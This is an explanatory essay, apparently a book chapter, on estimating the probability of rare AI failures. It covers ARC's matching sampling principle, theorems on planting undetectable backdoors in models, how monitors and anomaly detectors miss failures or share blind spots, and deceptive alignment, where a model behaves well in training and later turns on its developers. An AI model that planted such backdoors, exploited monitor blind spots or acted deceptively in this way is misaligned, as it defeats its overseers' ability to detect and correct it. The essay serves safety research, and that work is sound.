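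The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler, as long as one can calculate the importance weights. Such a sampler misses the same triggers that the red team misses. Training the model to lower its estimate doesn't help either, because in practice that is ordinary adversarial training.

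If n random tests from the original distribution all succeed, the developer can state an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate. This limit holds even if a hidden password triggers failures, because people in ordinary use would hardly ever type it. A search that finds no failures gives no such limit unless some of its tests came from the original distribution. Neither result applies to an attacker who knows the password.

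The probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of whatever it reads. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and the function distributes inputs among them as if at random, so a good estimate of the probability of any one hash is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. This estimate requires only knowledge of how the function works, and no example of the event.

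## Proofs and estimates for failures too rare to sample

The figure of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for a particular hash is a sensible guess that nobody has measured or proved. A developer who analyses a system instead of testing it could be after such a guess or after something much stronger. Suppose k of a system's N equally likely inputs lead to failure:

- A *proof of safety* shows that k = 0.
- An *exact count* finds k, and with it the failure probability k/N.
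- A *best guess* is a figure that may be wrong for this particular system but is about right on average over systems that look like it.

### Safety as a problem in logic

A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true or false. *Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. Alignment Research Center gives this example with five variables:

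(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and each clause is false for 4 of the 32 possible assignments. No assignment makes two clauses false at once, so 12 assignments fail and the other 20 satisfy the formula.

Suppose a controller fails exactly on the commands whose bits satisfy a formula F. This is Yao's construction with true and false swapped. The controller's failure probability is the share of assignments that satisfy F, so certifying that it meets a budget below 1/N means proving that F has no satisfying assignment. A method that could do this for every system could also decide satisfiability for every formula.

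An accurate enough estimate is at least as hard to get. If an estimate is off by less than 1/(2N), multiplying it by N gives a number less than one half from k, and rounding gives k exactly. For the 20-bit controller, an estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ with an error below 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ would mean exactly two commands fail.

Asking only for the right order of magnitude doesn't help much. An estimator that is always within a factor of ten of the true failure probability has to return zero when no input fails and a positive number when one does, so it also decides satisfiability. Random sampling avoids this difficulty because it guarantees only a small absolute error. With 10,000 tests, a developer can estimate any system's failure rate to within about a percentage point, however complicated its formula.

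Satisfiability is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists and that even approximate counting is hard in general.

Counting a formula's satisfying assignments can be hard even when a fast method can decide whether any exist. This happens when every clause has only two variables, where counting is as hard as it is for formulas in general.

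### Systems that are easy to check

These results imply that no method is likely to be fast for every system, but a developer only needs a method that is fast for one system. A computer that checks a billion cases a second can check all of the 20-bit controller's commands in a millisecond. If the action also depends on the previous command, checking all 2⁴⁰ pairs takes 18 minutes. If it depends on the previous three commands, checking all 2⁸⁰ combinations takes 38 million years.

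An engineer can often still complete the proof by using knowledge of the design. Suppose the controller stores nothing about earlier commands except whether an alarm is on. Then 2²¹ cases, one for each combination of command and alarm state, cover every possible history. The engineer has to prove that the controller has no other memory, but that may take only a few minutes with the circuit diagram.

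Researchers use a similar approach to verify neural networks. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, each of which passes a number on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, but a verifier can calculate bounds on each unit's input. If the bounds show that a unit's input is positive throughout the region of interest, the verifier can drop every combination in which that unit is off.

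In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of verification is NP-hard in general, but they also carried it out for networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly by checking a narrower property, such as whether any tiny change to one picture alters its label. Such a proof covers only inputs very close to that picture.

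Nobody has proved anything comparable about a general assistant, partly because of the model's size. Another difficulty is defining a catastrophe precisely enough to prove that none occurs. If the catastrophe detector C is a neural network, a verifier could in principle prove the exact mathematical statement "C(M(x)) = 0 for every x", but the proof would cover only the catastrophes that C flags.

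### A guess that is right on average

A guess can be reasonable even without a proof. The Alignment Research Center agenda describes a collection of functions on N inputs. Half of them never output 1, and the other half output 1 on a single input. The functions are scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell the two kinds apart. If an output of 1 is a catastrophe, what is the failure probability of a function picked at random from the collection?

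It is either 0 or 1/N, with equal chances, so the sensible guess is

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

This guess is always off by exactly 1/(2N), the smallest error at which rounding fails. An estimate with a smaller guaranteed error would let us tell which kind of function we had, which by assumption nobody can do.

The guess is accurate on average over many functions. A thousand of them contain about 500 failing inputs in total, so their true failure probabilities add up to about 500/N, and the guesses also add up to 500/N. For a single function, the guess can be badly misleading. A true failure probability below 1/N would mean that no input fails, but half the functions with a guess of 1/(2N) have a failing input. A developer who relies on the guess to conclude that the failure probability is below a budget of 1/N will be wrong half the time.

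A best guess can still help a developer choose between models, even though it can't serve as a certificate. Suppose an analysis gives one model a guess of 1/(2N) and finds in another a mechanism that would probably cause a catastrophe on one input in 10²⁰. No test would ever distinguish the two, but the first is clearly the better choice. A developer could also train a model to make the guess smaller, but the estimator would have to stay accurate throughout training. Otherwise, training may produce a model whose risk the estimator underestimates instead of a model that is safe.

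### Multiplying probabilities

The simplest way to estimate a very small probability is to break the event into less rare ones. Suppose, as in another Alignment Research Center example, that C flags an action only if some internal measurement of it is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Researchers find a feature of the model that drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the estimate is

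(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Sampling would need around 10⁴⁰ runs to see this happen once, while a few thousand runs are enough to measure probabilities of one in a hundred. Errors in the individual measurements do limited harm. If each is 10% too high, the product is about seven times too high. Everything depends on the independence:

| How the 20 features are related | Probability that all are active |
|---|---|
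| Independent | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Independent, except that one input in a billion activates all of them | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Always active together | 10⁻² |
| Two of them are never active together | 0 |

A million sample inputs would very probably look the same in the first two cases, but the first is far below the assistant's budget of 9 in 10¹⁵ and the second is 110,000 times that budget. Butler and Finelli ran into the same problem with separately written programs, but here researchers can look inside the model for a reason the features should or shouldn't occur together.

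Formulas show how much such a reason can matter. A random assignment satisfies a clause containing three different variables with probability 7/8. If C such clauses are treated as independent, the estimated probability of satisfying all of them is (7/8)ᶜ. For the five-variable formula above, this estimate is 0.67, while the true probability is 0.625. The estimate is slightly high because no assignment violates more than one clause.

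For a formula with 20 variables and 100 clauses, the independent estimate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, or between one and two satisfying assignments out of a million. That is exactly right on average if every variable is as likely to appear with a "not" as without. But if the formula contains no "not" at all, any assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy all the clauses at once. Alignment Research Center suggests working out the estimate separately for each possible number of true variables and taking the weighted average. For this formula, with its clauses otherwise random, the result is about 22,000 satisfying assignments, or 2%, so accounting for one easily visible fact about the formula raises the estimate by a factor of 13,000.

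If a controller failed on exactly these assignments, the crude estimate would have missed a failure rate of one in fifty. (A few hundred random tests would have caught it, so nobody should rely on an estimate of this kind without running some.)

The Center hopes that every large error of this sort has a cause that someone could point out. The crude estimate is justified only if the formula was picked at random. If some process selected the formula, there is information about that process that would improve the estimate. Training also selects a neural network's weights, so treating a trained model as a random network would give a very poor estimate of how it behaves.

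### Following a distribution through a network

For a neural network, the Center starts by joining M and C into one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with a description of the input distribution, such as a bell curve with a known mean and spread. It calculates approximately how the first layer changes that distribution, then how the second layer changes the result, and so on through the network. The estimate is the probability of a 1 in the final layer's distribution, calculated without running the network on any input.

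The simplest version describes each layer with a multivariate bell curve, which has a mean for every unit and a covariance for every pair of units. Another describes each layer as a sum of independent features. Researchers usually learn such features from samples, which won't contain any catastrophes. The Center found a way to calculate the training objective directly from the distribution, but the objective still mostly rewards an accurate description of typical behaviour. A feature for "lethality" might be essential for predicting catastrophe and almost useless for anything else, so the method may never learn it.

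The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer framework "fundamentally flawed", and a small example shows why. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 0 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half, with no visible pattern. The first layer takes x and passes on both x and y = h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. The two values always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%.

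The estimator can't detect any relationship between x and h(x), so after the first layer it models y as a coin toss independent of x. At the second layer it models the recalculated h(x) as another independent coin toss. Two such tosses match half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. If a network made 40 such checks with 40 different functions and caused a catastrophe when all of them passed, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, even though the network would fail on every input.

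To get this right, the estimator has to account for the fact that the two layers do the same calculation. The obvious remedy is to describe all the layers jointly, but this causes a problem whichever combinations of activity the description includes. If it includes only combinations that some real input could produce, it amounts to a distribution over real inputs, and its failure probability is above zero only if one of those inputs fails. For the scrambled functions, the estimator would then have to determine whether a failing input exists before it could return anything but zero, so it could not return 1/(2N). If the description also includes impossible combinations, a model that checks its own calculations for consistency would appear to fail checks that it always passes.

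To avoid this problem, the Center suggests tracking only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that a distribution with all of those values exists.

In Wu and Hilton's early experiments, the methods that extrapolated from a model's internal activity did worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu have since developed a method that also uses internal activity. It treats the event "the model outputs this token" as a region in the space of the model's final activations, which is smoother to explore than the space of prompts.

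### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center set itself a clearer target. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that anything random sampling can estimate about a network, an analysis of the network's structure can estimate at least as well for the same amount of computing. Alignment Research Center states it roughly as follows. For every network design M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

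- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- G is *mechanistic*.

Without a further condition, π could contain the answer. To prevent this, G has to produce an answer for each randomly chosen context, where a context is part of the network's input. There are far too many possible contexts for π to list the answers, so π has to describe how the network works.

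The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example illustrates it. Suppose an estimator's only information about the 20-bit controller is a rough calculation suggesting that it never fails. The estimator then runs the controller on 100 commands, and it fails on all of them. Sampling would put the failure rate close to 100%. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.01%, because it counts the 100 failures but has no structural reason to extrapolate from them to the other commands.

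This is perverse on its own, but the Center claims that if the controller fails on every command, there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation will return 100%. Not generalising guards against a model that training has shaped to look good on every input anyone has tried.

Matching sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If the failure probability is a tiny p, the variance is also about p, and with n runs' worth of computing the principle allows a typical error of √(p/n). That error is smaller than p only when n is larger than 1/p, which is 110 trillion for the assistant's budget. The Center expects that an estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The assistant's budget depends on this second conjecture.

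There also has to be a way to find the explanation. In the version of the principle that matters for practice, a second process tracks the model's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, using about as much computing as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of developing a model, which the Center calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the model, since only the estimator has to use it.

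### What the Center could do in 2026

The main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights over normally distributed inputs. Multilayer perceptrons are plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.

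Their method passes *cumulants* from layer to layer. The first two orders are the means and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, and are zero for an exact bell curve. In a wide random network these departures are small, so the method needs only the lowest few orders. If it keeps orders up to K in a network n units wide, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

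Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial units, but experiments with ReLU units agreed with it. In networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

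They tested the method on rare events by estimating how often a final unit's input exceeds a high threshold. With a computing budget equal to about 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% at about 2 in a million, which is 100 times lower than that limit. It was more accurate than every alternative they tried until probabilities fell to about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than the limit.

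This is the first good evidence that analysing a network's weights can give better estimates of a rare event's probability than running the network, and the advantage grows as the event gets rarer. But the event is a single number crossing a threshold in a network with no learned behaviour, and the probabilities estimated are still about a million times larger than the assistant's budget.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimator each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, some high-order departures from the bell curve may matter a great deal, and the explanation would have to identify which ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than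 ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, with a deadline of 17 October 2026.

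The Alignment Research Center has made more progress on objects simpler than networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats the number of satisfying assignments of a random formula as one case of a general problem. The earlier announcement of the matching sampling principle reported an algorithm for random formulas that competes with sampling. This algorithm doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern the worst formulas, because it only has to be accurate on average over random ones.

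### Doubts that it can work on real models

David Matolcsi, the former Center researcher, thinks that estimating low probabilities for real models may be impossible. As a test, Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random words from an English dictionary, to write a reply of at least 100 words that ends with a particular threat. Countless unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web as it writes, the answer also depends on what is on the web.

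Matolcsi also objected in 2025 that any explanation has to leave some facts unexplained. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity accounts for both. An explanation-finder that rewards deep explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. One that accepts unexplained facts too readily could accept the model's good behaviour without explaining it.

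According to the 2026 reply under the critique, the Center no longer plans to choose what to explain and now aims to explain everything that training put into a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing the games. The countless unimportant details that remain are like the values of a random function, and the estimator handles them with more computing time rather than a longer explanation.

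This answers the objection about what to leave out, but it requires a much bolder claim. It doesn't answer the question about the ten words, which still matters to a developer whose budget has to cover accidental failures.

*Returning to ARC* describes two bets behind the Center's approach. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the author considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the author gives less than an even chance. It adds that if the approach fails, the Center will quite probably know within 6 to 12 months of August 2026. Winer's Alignment Research Center essay says that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure matters, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

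### Backdoors and the limits of inspection

Theorems about *backdoors* show the limits of inspection when someone has hidden a rare trigger on purpose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), also from the Center, describes a game in which an attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A defender then sees the changed function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

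With unlimited computing, the outcome depends on how ε compares with 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, and it measures how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class. If ε is well below 1/d, the defender can win.

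A rough version of the defence shows why. The defender draws m random inputs, looks up the changed function's answers, and learns a copy of the function from them. If d is 1,000 and m is 100,000, the copy is wrong on about d/m, or 1%, of inputs. If ε is one in ten million, the chance that any of the m examples has a changed answer is also at most 1%. If none does, the defender has learned a copy of the original function. Allowing for both errors, the copy disagrees with the changed function on the trigger about 98% of the time. On an ordinary input the copy and the changed function agree about 99% of the time, so the defender flags any input on which they disagree.

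The attacker can win if ε can be as large as 1/d. For example, suppose there are d equally likely inputs and every combination of answers is allowed. Changing one answer then gives another allowed function, and nothing shows which answer changed.

If the 20-bit controller could be any function of its commands, d equals N, and the defence needs ε well below 1/N. Changing even one answer makes ε equal to 1/N, so the defence is guaranteed only when ε is too small for any trigger to exist. The defence becomes useful when the defender knows that the controller follows some simpler kind of rule, so that d is much smaller than N.

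The theorem also assumes that the trigger is random. An attacker who can choose the trigger may pick an input on which the copy is also wrong. The assumption also fails for a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, because the model itself determines that trigger.

Real defenders have limited computing power, but defence is still easier than learning for some classes of function, such as decision trees. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* shows that efficient defence is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting programs so that any two with the same size and behaviour cannot be told apart in practice. Most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated, and large neural networks can represent very complicated programs.

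The Alignment Research Center accepts that obfuscated weights would defeat its analysis in the worst case, so it wants to observe training, when the structure first enters the weights. A developer can do this for a model it trains itself, but not for one it downloads.

Even watching the training may not be enough if the person who trains the model is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, any model can be given a backdoor that is triggered by inputs with a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature, so no feasible number of tests will reveal the backdoor, though someone who reads the model might find the part that checks signatures. Second, for a particular family of learning methods based on random features,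 a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a log of the training would look normal to anyone who didn't know where those numbers came from.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to build backdoored models that no algorithm can tell from honest ones, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find small changes to an input that alter the model's answer, and the paper proves that this gives the owner an exponentially large advantage over everyone else.

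If no algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, then even an exact count of failing inputs must be nearly the same for both. No measurement of the failure probability could therefore expose the backdoor. The attacker's advantage is knowing how to find the failing inputs, so a proof that no input fails would make the backdoor harmless.

For some tasks, a developer can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer to a 20-bit command is whether a certain fixed set of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and a backdoored controller gets this wrong on one command in a thousand. To answer command x, the developer draws a random command r, makes a third command by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one, and runs the controller on r and the third command. The answer for x is "odd" exactly when the correct answers for these two commands differ. Each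 of the two is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that the controller gets at least one wrong is at most 2 in 1,000. This holds for every x, including commands that trigger the backdoor. Repeating the procedure with fresh random commands and taking a majority vote makes the chance of error as small as the developer likes.

An average-case guarantee thus becomes a guarantee for each input, at a failure rate about a thousand times 1/N. Goldwasser and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 to clean learned models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial rule. The correct answers to a general assistant's requests follow no such rule, and nobody knows how to recover the right answer to one request from the answers to other, random requests.

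## Miss rates of monitors and anomaly detectors

A developer who can't prove that the general assistant never fails, or estimate how often it does, can add a *monitor*, a second program that checks each output before it takes effect and blocks suspicious ones. The assistant's failure probability can then exceed the budget, as long as failures rarely get past the monitor.

A monitor's *miss rate*, m, is the share of failures that it doesn't flag. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it does flag. If the assistant fails with probability ε, a failure gets through with probability ε × m, so a per-use budget b requires

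m ≤ b / ε.

A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, but its false alarms make it useless. Suppose an assistant is used a billion times a day and fails about once a day, and the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. That produces about a million false alarms a day. If each alarm takes one minute to check, about 2,000 full-time reviewers would be needed to look for one real failure a day.

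A miss rate is an average over failures, so it depends on which failures are included. If a monitor is tested on 990 crude failures and catches them all, but misses all 10 subtle ones, its measured miss rate is 1%. If the assistant's failures in real use are all subtle, the miss rate is 100%. This equals the density-ratio bound, because subtle failures are 100 times more common in use than in the test. Developers usually have to invent their test failures, because real catastrophes are too rare to collect, so the measured rate is an average over the failures they thought of.

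If 1,000 of the 20-bit valve controller's commands fail and a deterministic monitor catches 99.9% of them, one failing command remains. When all N commands are equally likely, that command has probability 1/N, which exceeds the controller's budget, so the monitor must catch all 1,000.

### When one miss is enough

At one failure in a billion uses, the assistant fails about 1,095 times in three years. Suppose a single missed failure is a catastrophe and the assistant stays in use after each failure the monitor catches. Keeping the lifetime probability of catastrophe to 1% then requires a miss rate of at most 0.01/1,095, or about 9 in a million. A monitor that catches 99% of failures would miss about 11 of the 1,095.

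The requirement is much looser if the developer withdraws the assistant after the first catch. Only the first failure then matters, because the monitor either misses it, which is a catastrophe, or catches it, which ends the deployment. A miss rate of 1% is enough. This assumes that stopping is safe, but the Alignment Research Center points out that blocking an output could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback.

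If no single failure does lasting damage and the developer can fix a flaw after catching it once, even a monitor that catches only 10% of failures is useful. On average it misses 0.9/0.1 = 9 failures before its first catch, and the chance that it misses the first 50 is about 0.5%. If the flaw causes one failure a day, the developer learns of it after ten days on average. If the assistant has 100 separate flaws, about 900 failures get through before the developer has fixed every flaw, which may be acceptable if each failure costs a few dollars.

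### Two detectors with the same blind spot

If one detector misses 1% of failures and another also misses 1%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same failure with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Three such detectors would miss one failure in a million together, which is well within the 9 in a million that the assistant needs.

But suppose none of the detectors can recognise one kind of failure, which makes up 0.5% of the total. Each detector still has a miss rate of 1%, and half of its misses are in this blind spot. Two detectors together then miss slightly more than 0.5% of failures, about 50 times the product of their miss rates. Ten independent detectors would miss one failure in 10²⁰, but ten detectors with this blind spot miss one in 200.

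Measuring the detectors one at a time can't show how often they all miss the same failure. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 9 failures in a million get past all of them takes about 330,000 sample failures, each caught by at least one detector. These samples have to resemble the failures that will occur in use.

Monitors of advanced AI may share blind spots. *Returning to ARC* argues that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will probably stop working once people can't recognise such behaviour even after someone points it out. That would affect many methods at about the same time. The post gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

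### The smallest error rate that n cases can guarantee

A monitor usually gives each case a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the threshold from past cases with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. It assumes only that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

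Suppose a developer has scores for n known failures. The new case is also a failure, and its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. (Assume no ties.) If the monitor flags every case that scores at least as high as the lowest known failure, it misses the new failure only when that one has the lowest score of all. The probability of this is

1 / (n + 1).

No monitor can guarantee a lower miss rate from n failures without flagging everything. To see why, take any n + 1 failures and shuffle them. The developer calibrates the monitor on the first n and tests it on the last. Each failure is equally likely to be last. If the monitor would miss j of them when their turn came, its miss rate is j/(n + 1). Since j is a whole number, a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) means that j is 0. The guarantee must hold whatever the n + 1 failures happen to be, so the monitor has to flag any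 case it could ever see. (This assumes a deterministic monitor that ignores the order of its calibration cases.)

The argument also works for a monitor calibrated on n normal cases. If its false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be below 1/(n + 1), the monitor must never flag a normal case, whatever that case looks like, so it can't flag anything.

With n = 999, the limit is one in 1,000:

| Guaranteed error rate | Calibrated on 999 failures (limits misses) | Calibrated on 999 normal cases (limits false alarms) |
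|---|---|---|
| 1% | Flags scores at or above the 10th lowest failure | Flags scores above the 10th highest normal case |
| 0.1% | Flags scores at or above the lowest failure | Flags scores above the highest normal case |
| 0.09% | Flags everything | Flags nothing |

This argument counts calibration cases in the same way that the earlier one counted inputs to turn a failure probability below 1/N into a worst-case guarantee. To guarantee the assistant's miss rate of 9 in a million without flagging everything, the developer would need about 110,000 examples of catastrophic failure. With no examples, n is 0 and 1/(n + 1) is 1, so the monitor must flag everything to guarantee any miss rate below 1.

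The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases. With the threshold at the lowest score among 999 failures, the miss rate averages 0.1%, but by the rule of three, about one set in 20 gives a threshold with a miss rate above 0.3%.

In practice, developers mostly have data from normal cases. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a monitor for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. A model learns to predict what the robot's cameras will show next, and its uncertainty serves as the suspicion score. They set the threshold using only successful runs, which limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. A monitor that scored runs at random could have the same guarantee, and with a 10% false-alarm rate it would miss about 90% of failures.

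Successive moments within a run are not exchangeable, so Ward and colleagues reduce each run to a single number, the highest smoothed score. They also warn that worn parts, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can invalidate the guarantee.

### Asking why an output looks good

The monitors described so far look for unusual scores. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes checking whether a model produced a good-looking result for the usual reason. Its example is a diamond in a vault. In training, the model predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond, and they do so because the diamond is still there. Later, the model might predict the same picture because someone will swap the diamond for a fake, in which case the usual explanation no longer applies.

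The post describes a training set, one new input x*, and a function f that combines the model with some property of its output. The test measures how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on the training set comes from the mechanisms that explain f's variation on that set. Because the result depends on how the model handles the input, an odd-looking input can pass and an ordinary-looking one can fail.

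*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to judge each input as it arrives by examining how the model processes it, instead of averaging over a distribution that may leave out the trigger. The developer doesn't need to have predicted the trigger, such as a message containing the factors of RSA-2048. For the related problem of backdoors, ARC expects that recognising an attack when given the input will be "radically easier" than finding the backdoor from the model alone.

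ARC's proposed test takes a worst case over explanations. Suppose researchers have listed the reasons for good-looking results in training, with the share of results due to each. They believe that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for at most a small share t, but they don't know which reasons are bad. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − t of the results could then be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new result if at least one such set doesn't explain it.

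This can produce many false alarms. ARC gives the example of a billion equally common good reasons and t equal to one in a billion. Any single reason could be the bad one, so the monitor can't clear any result that depends on just one of them. t has to be at least as large as the total share of bad reasons, but smaller than the share of the rarest good reason to avoid false alarms on familiar cases. This is a strict requirement on the training data, because all the bad reasons together have to be rarer than any single good one.

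New situations cause more trouble for the monitor. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever defence against a thief is a new reason for the diamond to stay safe, so the monitor may flag it. ARC suggested using several sensors to distinguish such a defence from tampering. The camera and the pressure plate agree because the diamond is there, whether the model defended it or no thief came. If there was tampering, they agree for some other reason.

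It is also unclear whether mechanisms can always be told apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test, which picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also pass for every choice of a. They pass for a different reason than primes do, but someone who knew only the Fermat test couldn't tell the two apart. Better tests exist, so this isn't a counterexample, but nobody knows how to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. The post gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

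### Objections, and results so far

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi mainly objects that nobody can say where the line between usual and unusual reasons lies. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI builds its own swarm to defend the diamond. Matolcsi doubts that any definition would count the AI's swarm as a usual reason and tampering as an unusual one. Other researchers at the Center expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this, but Matolcsi expected them whenever a thief used a slightly different drill.

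A deceptively aligned model arguably behaves well in training and turns on its developers later for the same reason, which is to gain power. An anomaly detector that checks whether a model is acting for its usual reason would miss the betrayal if it defined that reason broadly, and would flag harmless novelty if it defined it narrowly.

Matolcsi also considers an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the monitor must detect when a fast, untrusted model would give a different one. The monitor must run as quickly as the fast model, so it can't run the slow one. This removes the question of what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi is still pessimistic. A strong chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games often choose the same move, yet it is hard to imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search.

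The most basic worry in the post is that there is no algorithm to criticise. Mike Winer largely agrees in a 2026 essay for the Alignment Research Center. Winer writes that the method would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer lists the method as an optional part of the Center's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner" while researchers work on explaining why models do well.

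Simpler versions exist. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and with a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They fitted anomaly detectors to the models' internal activity on easy, correctly answered questions, then tested them on harder questions with new names.

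Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it finds a randomly chosen faulty case more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No detector worked for every model and task. The best detectors scored 1 or nearly 1 on arithmetic, but for Llama the best score was only 0.74 on judging a text's sentiment and 0.58 on city populations, although the model had learned the faulty behaviour on both.

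Averaged over tasks, the best detector that saw only trusted examples had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. If the scores of normal and faulty cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 misses about 80% of the faulty cases when its threshold is set for 1% false alarms. Catching the other 20% could be enough when failures are repeated and recoverable. Johnston and colleagues likewise conclude that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve for high-stakes ones.

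The study also found signs that detectors share weaknesses. Two detectors based on the models' activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their AUROC scores. For another pair, the correlation was 0.99. Detectors that measured how changes inside the model affect its answer were less similar to these, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance.

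An earlier report by the same group, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, found that detection worked better on batches of test cases than on one case at a time. Batch detection is useful to a developer who can wait for a batch, but less so when the first failure has to be caught.

### A detector that almost never catches anything

The Alignment Research Center's plan uses the catastrophe detector C differently. Checking every output with C might take too many resources, so researchers instead use it to define a probability, which they estimate and then train the model to reduce. According to a reply in the comments under the Center's post on tail risk, C can serve this purpose even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe.

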